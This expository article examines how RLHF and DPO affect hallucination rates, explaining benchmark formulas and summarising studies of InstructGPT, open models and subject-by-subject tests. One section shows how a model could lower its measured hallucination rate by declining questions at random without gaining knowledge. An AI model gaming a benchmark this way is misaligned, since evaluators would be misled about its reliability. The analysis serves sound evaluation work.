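# How preference-based training affects hallucination rates across different domains

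## How preference training works and how fabricated answers are counted

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, or write summaries containing information that is not in the original document. Researchers call this hallucination, or fabrication.

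Preference-based training is one of the later stages in building a chat model. People compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those they picked. Sometimes another AI model does the comparing. This training could make models fabricate less, since most people prefer true answers to false ones, but it could also make them fabricate more, because raters like answers that sound complete and confident and often lack the time or expertise to check facts. The effect could also differ between a question about medicine and a request to summarise a contract. Interpreting the evidence requires some knowledge of the training procedure and of the several quantities called "hallucination rate".

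### From predicting text to predicting approval

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer a question, and may just as well follow it with another question, as in an exam paper. The training objective also does not distinguish true text from false, since it measures only how well the model predicts the next token.

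OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still a convenient example of the later stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from a pretrained model, GPT-3. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

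Then came the comparisons. For each prompt in a larger set of 33,000, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used the pairs to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, predicting how much raters would like the answer. Fitting means adjusting the network until this loss, averaged over the pairs, is as small as possible:

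loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The two r's are the scores of the answers that the rater preferred and rejected. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which turns any number d into a probability between 0 and 1. Here d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and σ(d) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the same answer. If both answers have the same score, the estimate is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is two points behind. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

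In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, and this time no person ranks them. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifts the language model towards answers with a higher value of

r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

In this expression, x is the prompt and y the answer. π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model from the earlier stage gives it. When the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the reward is not reduced. When the new model is ten times as likely to give the answer, the reward falls by 2.3 times β, a constant that the developer chooses. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.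 Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests.

Together, the comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It still learns what people want from the same kind of paired comparisons, using the same loss, but it replaces each score r with β times the logarithm of the probability ratio above. Training therefore directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model.

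### Where truth comes in

Neither formula has a term for truth. A true statement gets a higher reward than a false one only if raters noticed the difference in similar cases and chose on that basis. Suppose one answer to a legal question cites a real case and another cites an invented case with a plausible name. A rater who does not look up the cases will choose on other grounds, perhaps clearer prose, and the pair then trains the reward model to favor clearer prose. If both answers contain the same false statement, the reward model learns nothing about that statement, because an error in both answers does not help explain why the rater preferred one.

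Raters may also see an error and prefer the answer anyway, depending largely on their instructions. OpenAI's contractors were supposed to consider truthfulness, but Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

The signal is also noisy. Contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. These figures cover all kinds of preferences, so they do not measure how often the disagreements were about facts.

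The drift penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned model it started from, including any tendency that model had to fabricate. That tendency changes only where the reward for changing it outweighs the penalty. If an AI judge replaces the human raters, the formulas stay the same, but training is limited by what the judge can detect.

Preference-based training can still reduce fabrication when raters recognize that an answer is false and care about it, because the reward model can learn from their preferences. The size of the effect should depend on how easy the facts are to check, which is one reason to expect different results for different tasks.

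### Tasks and subjects

The most important distinction is between tasks that come with a source text and tasks that don't. In tasks with a source, which papers often call "closed-domain", the answer may use only the text that the user supplies. Examples include summarising a report and answering questions about a contract. A rater can check these answers against the text. When a model answers from memory, the rater has to know the answer or look it up.

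Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give examples of three kinds of error in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of hallucination research. In the first, a model contradicts the text it was given. Asked to summarise a few sentences about a friend named Hill, it writes about a friend named Lucas. In the second, a model gets a fact wrong from memory. It names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, when the right answer is Dulce of Barcelona. In the third, a model contradicts itself. It names Adam Silver as commissioner of the National Basketball Association, then a few lines later calls him Stern, the name of a previous commissioner. Zhang and colleagues also count every unverifiable claim as a fabrication, though they acknowledge that this is open to dispute. A stricter or looser rule on unverifiable claims changes the count even when the models' answers stay the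 same.

Ouyang and colleagues used "hallucination" only for tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text. For answers from memory, they used TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions that tests whether a model's statements about the world are true. Tasks based on a supplied text were a small part of what OpenAI's customers wanted at the time. Summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text together made up under 9% of the prompts for the reward model, compared with 12% for questions without a supplied text and 46% for free writing.

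The word "domain" has two meanings in this literature. In "closed-domain" it describes the task, but in most other places it means a subject, such as medicine or law. Here it means a subject unless stated otherwise. Task and subject vary independently. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, checks the finished document against source files and gives no credit for a task if the document contains a material hallucination. The same company's AA-Omniscience benchmark also has legal questions, but the model must answer them from memory. A model could therefore do well on one of these legal tests and badly on the other.

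Some benchmarks list "open domain" as a subject alongside fields like medicine or finance, and use it for general questions that belong to no particular field. A row with that label does not compare answers from memory with answers based on a source.

### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Researchers calculate hallucination rates with several different denominators. For short questions, the simplest rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. For longer output, researchers often report the share of responses that contain a hallucination. Contractors on the InstructGPT project, for instance, marked whether each response contained one. Under this method, a response with one false sentence counts the same as a response with ten. Other researchers split each long answer into separate claims and report the share of claims that are false. If a model writes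 ten short biographies of 20 claims each, with one false claim in every biography, its hallucination rate is 100% of responses but 5% of claims.

The fourth denominator is all questions that the model did not answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, whose scores now appear widely in model comparisons, uses this denominator.

The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six subjects: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short, exact answer. The model being tested answers without documents or search tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

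A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct and one of 28.0 is incorrect. The grader's instructions also cover some hedged replies. In one worked example, a model says that it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This reply is graded "not attempted" even though Ginet is the correct answer.

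With c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define three scores:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy and the net score are calculated over all questions. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from the denominator, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because their denominators differ, accuracy and the hallucination rate can add up to more than 100%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, for example, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%.

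Version 1.1, from October 2026, keeps these formulas. Artificial Analysis says this version has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added some new ones, and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

In late 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, as the leader on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and the remaining 9% were partially correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere between about 51% and 63%.

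So the same set of answers gives a rate of 12% or 57%, and both are correct. Users who want to know how often to expect a false answer to questions this hard need the 12% rate. The 57% rate describes what the model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer.

The second figure can rise even as a model's errors become rarer, because a model that learns more facts has fewer questions in the denominator. The best model in the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which implies that it answered about 31% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate by the benchmark's formula was about 49%, lower than that of Fable 5.2, although Opus gave wrong answers more than twice as often. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough.

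Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is at the other end of the list, with a hallucination rate of 4% at its medium setting, but it answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2, at different settings, holds the top three net scores from Artificial Analysis. The lowest of these is 64, so Carbon's net score at medium can be no higher than 64. Combined with a 4% hallucination rate, that puts Carbon's accuracy at about 66% or less. In every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 therefore answered at least 13 more correctly than Carbon, but it gave 12 wrong answers, compared with at most about four for Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

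Artificial Analysis weighs accuracy and hallucination in more than one way. When Carbon came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed it first on AA-Omniscience at its high setting. The company's general Intelligence Index counts accuracy and the absence of hallucination separately and gives accuracy twice the weight. On those weights, a model with a 4% hallucination rate would need an accuracy of about 53% to match Fable 5.2, compared with about 68% to match it on net score.

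### Why a model that declines more can look better

When a model abstains, for example by replying "I don't know", the question counts in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator. A model can therefore lower its rate by abstaining more often, with no gain in knowledge. For example, a hypothetical model might answer 40 out of 100 questions reliably but only be able to guess at the other 60, getting ten of them right by luck. The table compares three ways this model could behave.

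| Behaviour | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Declines half the questions at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| Declines the 60 it would guess at | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% | 40 |

The third row shows a real improvement. The model has no more facts than before, but it separates the facts it has from those it lacks, so a user can rely on its answers. This is close to calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The second row shows no such improvement, because the model is wrong just as often when it answers. Its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula has still fallen from 100% to 33%.

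The net score is harder to game, because a model that abstains at random loses right answers along with wrong ones. But a model that scores below zero gives more wrong answers than right ones, so it could raise its score even by skipping questions at random. In the 2025 results, 33 of 36 models scored below zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. No real model came close to declining every question, though one attempted only 42% of them.

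In a milder case from their results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of just 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 81% for GPT-5 at its high setting. From these figures, Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Haiku's net score is slightly better, at roughly −6 against −10, because it left about 62% of questions without a full answer, compared with about 12% for GPT-5. Something similar probably explains why LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the late-2026 list, at 8%. Among models whose size is public, accuracy on the 2025 version rose with size, so knowledge is unlikely to explain such a small model's low rate.

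A refusal leaves the user without an answer, a drawback that a hallucination rate does not measure. Zhang and colleagues treat "Sorry, I don't know" in reply to an answerable question as a separate fault, under-informativeness. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues reported one score for truthful answers and another for answers that are both truthful and informative. "I have no comment" counts only toward the first score.

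Preference-based training can change how often a model declines to answer as well as how often it is right. A model may learn to guess if raters dislike refusals, or to withhold answers it could have given if they reward caution. Readers cannot tell from a single hallucination rate whether a model's knowledge or its willingness to answer has changed.

Leaderboard scores also don't isolate the effect of preference-based training. They describe finished products, and developers combine this training with much else, including rewards that a program computes by checking answers against known solutions. A score may also combine results from more than one model. The entries for Fable 5.2 are labeled "default fallback", and when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's fallback mechanism passed about 8% of tasks, which a safety filter had flagged, to a different Claude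 model. To find out what preference-based training does, researchers have to test the same model on the same questions before and after that stage, and count declined answers separately from wrong ones.

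## Whether human feedback reduces fabrication overall

OpenAI compared fabrication rates before and after preference-based training when it introduced InstructGPT in 2022, and people still disagree about what the comparison showed. InstructGPT fabricated less often than GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, but more often than the supervised version from before preference-based training. In several later studies, other models gave more false answers, or more confident ones, after preference-based training.

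### InstructGPT and GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks that require answers based only on a supplied text, OpenAI's contractors found hallucinations in 41% of GPT-3's responses to customers' requests and 21% of InstructGPT's. Both figures combine models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, because there was too little data to separate the sizes in the main comparison.

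The requests probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Customers had written them as instructions for early InstructGPT models, and a pretrained model may continue an instruction instead of following it. In one published sample, the prompt contains a news passage about US unemployment and asks for one good trend and one bad one. GPT-3 continued the article and made up several statistics, including a claim that more than eight million people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points as asked, but it suggested that recent job gains were larger than in earlier months, although the passage describes them as slowing. The contractor who wrote the example answer also misquoted 866,000 as 860,000.

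Part of the drop from 41% to 21% may therefore come from InstructGPT attempting the task at all, not from it following the source more closely.

### The supervised model in between

A chart in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the models, also includes a figure for the supervised model.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
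| Hallucination rate, share of responses (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22% | 21% | 41% |

All these figures combine the three model sizes. The announcement does not explain why its hallucination rate for InstructGPT is 17% when the paper's is 21%, but both are well above 8% and well below 41%.

The full training process for InstructGPT cut the hallucination rate by more than half. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for all of that reduction, and the rate then doubled between the supervised model and InstructGPT. OpenAI presented the results as an improvement, while some commentators cited them as evidence that RLHF makes hallucination worse. Both had the numbers right, but the supervised model is the better baseline for measuring the effect of preference-based training.

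The supervised model isn't a perfect baseline, though. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes over the contractors' example answers, but they started reinforcement learning from models trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. They also included pretraining text during reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT saw more ordinary web text than the supervised model did, which could have made it behave more like GPT-3. Some of the rise from 8% to 17% may be due to these differences rather than to training on preferences.

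Length could also matter, because the contractors marked whole responses and a longer response has more chances to include something false. In another published sample, the prompt gives a recipe and asks for a shopping list. The contractor's example answer lists only the ingredients. InstructGPT's list includes quantities that do not appear in the recipe, such as eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. A rater could find the longer list more useful and still mark it as fabricated.

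Overall, the contractors preferred the RLHF models' answers to the supervised models'. This does not mean that they liked the fabrications, since they could prefer a response that followed instructions better despite a fabricated detail.

### TruthfulQA gives a different pattern

On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning made almost no difference, and the gain came with RLHF. The benchmark has 817 questions, many about common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Web text repeats these myths, so a model that imitates it will often repeat them too.

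Ouyang and colleagues describe the gains in their human evaluation as small but significant. The gains were much larger when they used specially trained models to score the answers. The table gives the share of answers that these models classified as both truthful and informative when the prompt contained a few sample questions and answers.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
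|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19% | 27% | 52% | 29% |
| 6 billion | 19% | 25% | 57% | 46% |
| 175 billion | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |

Mixing in pretraining text lowered the score at every size and removed most of the smallest model's gain. That model, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, was also the exception in the human evaluation, where it did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. According to the automatic judges, it gave more answers that were both truthful and informative than GPT-3 did, but slightly fewer that were truthful (30% against 31%).

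The prompt also changed the results. One version told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The largest supervised model then gave truthful answers 85% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. It avoided false answers mainly by giving uninformative ones. The largest model trained with RLHF, without pretraining text, also held back often, but 94% of its answers were truthful and 59% were both truthful and informative.

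TruthfulQA's creators chose many of its questions because GPT-3 answered them incorrectly, so the benchmark makes any later model look slightly better than it is. On the remaining questions, the gain was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

### Training on a public preference dataset

OpenAI screened its contractors, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Researchers outside the large companies usually rely on public preference data. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested how training on such data affects truthfulness, as well as toxicity, bias, ethics and privacy.

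Li and colleagues used four small, older models: Meta's Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), a family of open models built for research. Their training data was about 100,000 comparisons from HH, a public Anthropic dataset in which people judged two AI-written replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained separate copies of the result with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation. The reward model used for proximal policy optimisation picked the preferred reply in 69% of comparisons it had not seen.

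Li and colleagues measured truthfulness by turning TruthfulQA into a multiple-choice test. The model picked the one correct answer from four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both training methods. This appears to be a relative change, since they calculated their figure for ethics that way. If so, a model that began at 40% would end at about 30%.

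Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall in truthfulness. The paper's high-level summary also marks both preference methods as harmful to truthfulness, but their effect was smaller. In InstructGPT, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning left the TruthfulQA score about the same and RLHF raised it. However, the supervised stages used very different data. OpenAI's models imitated answers that people had written for training, while the Pythia and Llama models imitated AI-written replies that had only been preferred to one alternative.

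Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the data. General-purpose preference datasets are seldom selected for truthfulness, so many of the comparisons may fail to improve it or may reduce it. To test this, they estimated how much each training example contributed to the change in a model's behaviour. Their method approximates how the model's loss on a test question would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They then averaged the estimates into a score between −1 and 1, where a positive score means that the examples tended to push the model in the direction it actually moved.

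The truthfulness scores for Llama-7B were 0.075 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.036 for proximal policy optimisation and −0.018 for DPO. This fits the finding that the supervised stage caused most of the loss in truthfulness, although the scores are small and the pattern in Pythia-6.9B is less clear. Li and colleagues interpret a score near or below zero as a sign that a few examples caused most of the change.

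One example judged likely to do harm is a question about the best-selling candy in the United States. The preferred reply avoids the question and says "There's a lot of candy!" The rejected reply names a trade association that compiles the data but adds that the data is not public. Neither reply names a candy, so training on this pair doesn't teach a model which one sells best.

The study is careful about its stages, but it supports only a limited conclusion about fabrication, because a model can get worse at multiple choice without inventing more when it writes its own answers. Li and colleagues expect larger models to behave similarly because earlier research did not find them more trustworthy in these respects. However, InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA improved with size, which is a reason to doubt that expectation.

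### Open models before and after training

More recently, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained and chat versions of five open models on 22,267 factual questions from two standard sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory. A program marked an answer as correct if it contained the right name or an accepted variant.

They also calculated the model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. They counted a wrong answer with a mean of at least 0.95 as a confident error. All percentages below are shares of all questions.

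| Model | Correct, pretrained | Correct, chat version | Confident errors, pretrained | Confident errors, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.5% | 9.3% |

Accuracy fell by between 8 and 11 percentage points in every pair, but fabrication may not have risen. The scoring counts "I don't know" as wrong because it does not contain the right name, so a chat model that abstained more often would also look less accurate.

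The rise in confident errors is harder to attribute to caution. Huang and colleagues report that blind audits confirmed more than 98.6% of the hallucinations checked. Calibration also got much worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 percentage points to 26.

This makes fabrication harder to catch. One common way to detect it is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. With the pretrained models, this method separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the chat versions, it scored 0.51. Huang and colleagues also took the questions that the chat model had confidently answered wrong and asked each one ten more times. For 68% of these errors, the model kept giving the same false name.

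Some of the increase comes from the format of the conversation. The pretrained models saw a few sample questions and answers, while the chat models received each question in their usual chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three chat models the same plain prompts as the pretrained ones, the number of confident errors dropped sharply:

| Model | Pretrained | Chat version, chat format | Chat version, plain prompt |
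|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With plain prompts instead of the chat format, about half of the rise remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. These counts support a weaker claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for most of the rise. The effects of the weight changes and the chat format are hard to separate, since a model learns how to respond to the format during the same training that changes its weights.

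The confidence measure may also exaggerate the difference. If a model gives a one-token answer with a probability of 50%, its confidence is 0.5. If it puts the same guess into a 14-token sentence and is certain of the other 13 tokens, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95. Answering in full sentences could therefore make an uncertain error count as a confident one.

Comparing a pretrained model with a finished chat model also leaves open which stage was responsible. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because its developers released a version of the model after every stage. For the version with 8 billion parameters, which starts from Llama 3.1, Huang and colleagues measured the following shares of confident errors:

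| Stage just completed | Confident errors |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% |
| DPO | 2.79% |
| Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward | 3.83% |

DPO added 1.6 percentage points to the rate, more than either of the other stages. But the rate also rose during supervised fine-tuning and during the last stage, which does not use preferences. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports higher hallucination rates in models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning or on long written reasoning. Preference-based training is one of several things that can make a model more confident when it is wrong.

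### Why DPO can make a model too confident

Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the DPO loss, which the model can always lower by widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The gradient toward a wider gap is proportional to σ(−d), where d is the current gap. This value is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred answer is two points ahead and 0.02 when it is four points ahead, but it never reaches zero.

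Training therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart even if they concern a fact the model has not learned. Huang and colleagues argue that such a model can still reduce the loss by making its choice of words more extreme, so it becomes certain without becoming better informed. The endless push follows directly from the formula, but only an experiment can show whether it makes a model overconfident about other questions.

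They trained a Mistral-7B chat model for ten passes over the same preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training and 1,630 after one pass, almost no change. After eight passes it made 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen to 43.8%, from 47.6% after the first pass. When they capped the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

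The ceiling made a large difference, which supports their explanation. But ten passes is a deliberate stress test, and a single pass did almost no harm to this model. DPO had a larger effect on a Llama 3.1 model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, raising its confident errors from 102 to 132. With Qwen3-8B, the gap did not grow out of control, and the ceiling made no real difference.

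### How the baseline, task and preference data change the answer

Comparing a preference-trained model with its supervised version isolates the effect of the preference stage, while comparing it with the pretrained model measures the effect of all the training that turned a text predictor into an assistant. The choice of baseline can change the size of the result or reverse it, as it did for InstructGPT. In Tülu 3, the rate of confident errors after DPO was ten times the pretrained model's rate but 2.4 times the supervised model's. A model that has already had a lot of chat training may show little further change, as the Mistral model did after one pass.

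Results from one task also do not carry over to another. InstructGPT became better at avoiding popular myths but was worse than its supervised version at keeping to a supplied text. PopQA differs from both tasks because many of its questions concern obscure people and things.

The preference data is the part of this training that developers can most easily change. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), researchers used DPO to further train seven open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 10 for factual reliability, and any response below 5 counted as a hallucination. Training on ordinary preference pairs raised the share of responses that were hallucinations in at least three of the models, from 18% to 24% for Qwen2-7B, from 10% to 14% for Gemma-2-2B and from 7% to 9% for Gemma-2-9B.

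The researchers also tried a version of DPO that accounts for factual accuracy when learning from the pairs. With it, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 42% to 8%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the AI judge that measured it can miss errors or mistake a confident style for accuracy. But the same judge scored the ordinary pairs, so the contrast suggests that the problem is more what the pairs reward than learning from pairs itself.

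Training a model on more factual answers does not always reduce hallucination much. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers selected responses with a high VeriScore, an automatic measure of how well evidence supports a text's claims. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on these responses reduced hallucination only modestly, because even the preferred responses contained errors. If one biography has two false claims and another has five, training the model to prefer the first still makes it more likely to write a biography with two false claims.

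## How the effect differs from subject to subject

Most of the measurements so far combine questions on many subjects. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two small models on each of five subjects, before and after training. (This is not the group of Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, who studied training on public preference data.) Fabrication fell in every subject by at least one measure, but the samples were too small to show much about how the subjects differ.

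### A before-and-after test in five subjects

Alpaca and Vicuna are 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023. Their developers used supervised fine-tuning but no preference-based training, so the models are a suitable baseline.

Li, Chen and colleagues built HaluEval 2.0 from existing collections. It has 8,770 questions in biomedicine, finance, science, education and "open domain", meaning general questions based on Wikipedia. To find hard questions, they had ChatGPT answer each candidate three times and kept those where its answers differed enough in meaning. They set aside 1,000 questions for testing, about 200 per subject, and used the rest for training.

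During training, the chat model answered questions and GPT-4 corrected any false statements in each answer, in up to five rounds. Li, Chen and colleagues paired each original answer with its corrected version, marking the corrected one as preferred. They fitted a reward model to these pairs and trained the chat model with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

They call this RLHF, but no person compared the answers. The preferred answer was always the one GPT-4 had corrected, so the experiment tests AI feedback aimed at factual accuracy, not ordinary human preferences. OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-4, but mixed the resulting pairs with other preference data.

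GPT-4 also evaluated the responses by listing the factual claims in each one and marking each claim as true, false or unknown. Only false claims counted as hallucinations. The table shows the share of responses with at least one false claim.

| Subject | Alpaca before | Alpaca after | Change (points) | Vicuna before | Vicuna after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 75.56% | 67.02% | −8.5 | 72.59% | 70.85% | −1.7 |
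| Finance | 73.40% | 70.06% | −3.3 | 73.06% | 70.33% | −2.7 |
| Science | 47.95% | 47.00% | −1.0 | 49.49% | 48.50% | −1.0 |
| Education | 78.84% | 63.95% | −14.9 | 70.78% | 68.32% | −2.5 |
| Open domain | 65.34% | 55.29% | −10.1 | 64.52% | 53.75% | −10.8 |

These rates are much higher than a user would have met in practice, because the questions were chosen to be difficult.

### Which changes are larger than chance

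Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the training helped most in biomedicine and open domain, and only mildly in highly specialised subjects such as science. The open-domain results fit this conclusion, since Vicuna had its largest drop in hallucination there and Alpaca its second largest. The biomedicine results fit less well, since Vicuna improved by less than 2 points there and Alpaca improved much more in education.

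With only about 200 questions per subject, some of these changes could also be due to chance. Suppose that the results before and after training came from two separate samples of n responses. The change would then have to be larger than

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of responses with a false claim before and after training. If training had no effect, a change this large would still turn up about one time in 20. With 200 responses and shares around 70%, the threshold is 9 points. With shares near 50%, it is about 10.

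Three of the ten changes pass this test: Alpaca's in education and both models' in open domain. Alpaca's change in biomedicine falls just short. With ten changes, though, it is more likely that at least one would be large by chance. A stricter threshold that accounts for this would be 12 to 14 points, and only Alpaca's change in education would pass it. Still, the two models improved by almost the same amount in open domain, so chance is a less likely explanation there.

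There may have been fewer than 200 usable responses, because any share of exactly 200 is a multiple of 0.5%, and only the two science figures after training are. Li, Chen and colleagues may have left out responses with no factual claims, such as refusals. If open domain had 170 usable responses, the threshold there would be a little over 10 points, and Alpaca's result would no longer meet it.

A paired analysis could detect smaller changes, since each model answered the same questions before and after training. Alpaca's drop in biomedicine amounts to about 17 responses in 200, but the published percentages don't show how many responses training fixed and how many it introduced errors into. If it fixed 27 and introduced errors into 10 others, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the drop, but if it fixed 50 and introduced errors into 33, chance would still be plausible.

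Comparing subjects with each other is harder still, because the change in each subject has its own sampling error. Two subjects differ clearly only if their changes are about 13 points apart. Five subjects give ten comparisons for each model, or 20 in all. Only Alpaca's drops of 14.9 points in education and 1.0 in science are far enough apart, and only narrowly. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons.

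There is better evidence that the training reduced fabrication overall. The share of responses with a false claim fell in all ten cases. Averaged over the five subjects, it fell by 7.6 points for Alpaca and 3.7 for Vicuna, and the threshold for each average was about 4 points. Researchers would need roughly 1,400 test questions in each subject for a 5-point difference between two subjects to pass the same kind of test.

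### What else could make the subjects differ

Even a clear difference between subjects might come from the amount of training data rather than the subject matter. Open domain had the most, with about 2,800 training questions left after the test questions were set aside, compared with 1,500 in education, 1,300 in biomedicine, 1,200 in science and 900 in finance.

A question was also useful for training only if the model's answer contained an error for GPT-4 to correct. On the full question set, Alpaca made at least one false claim in 66% of its open-domain responses and 41% of its science responses. At those rates, open domain would have supplied about 1,800 training pairs and science about 500. Alpaca's three largest improvements were in the three subjects with the most training questions, and Vicuna's largest was in open domain. Five subjects are too few to separate the effect of more training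 from the effect of the subject.

The kinds of questions also differ by subject. For science, Li, Chen and colleagues used a template to turn each claim in a collection of scientific claims into a question, for example by adding "Can you provide some explanations to this statement?" A model can answer part of such a question by restating the claim, which may be one reason science had the lowest rates even before training. The finance and education questions are more open-ended and come mostly from everyday conversations and websites.

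Specialisation does not explain the pattern well either. Experts wrote the questions in both biomedicine and science, yet Alpaca improved by 8.5 points in one and 1 point in the other. Both models improved by only about 3 points in finance, which Li, Chen and colleagues class as open-ended.

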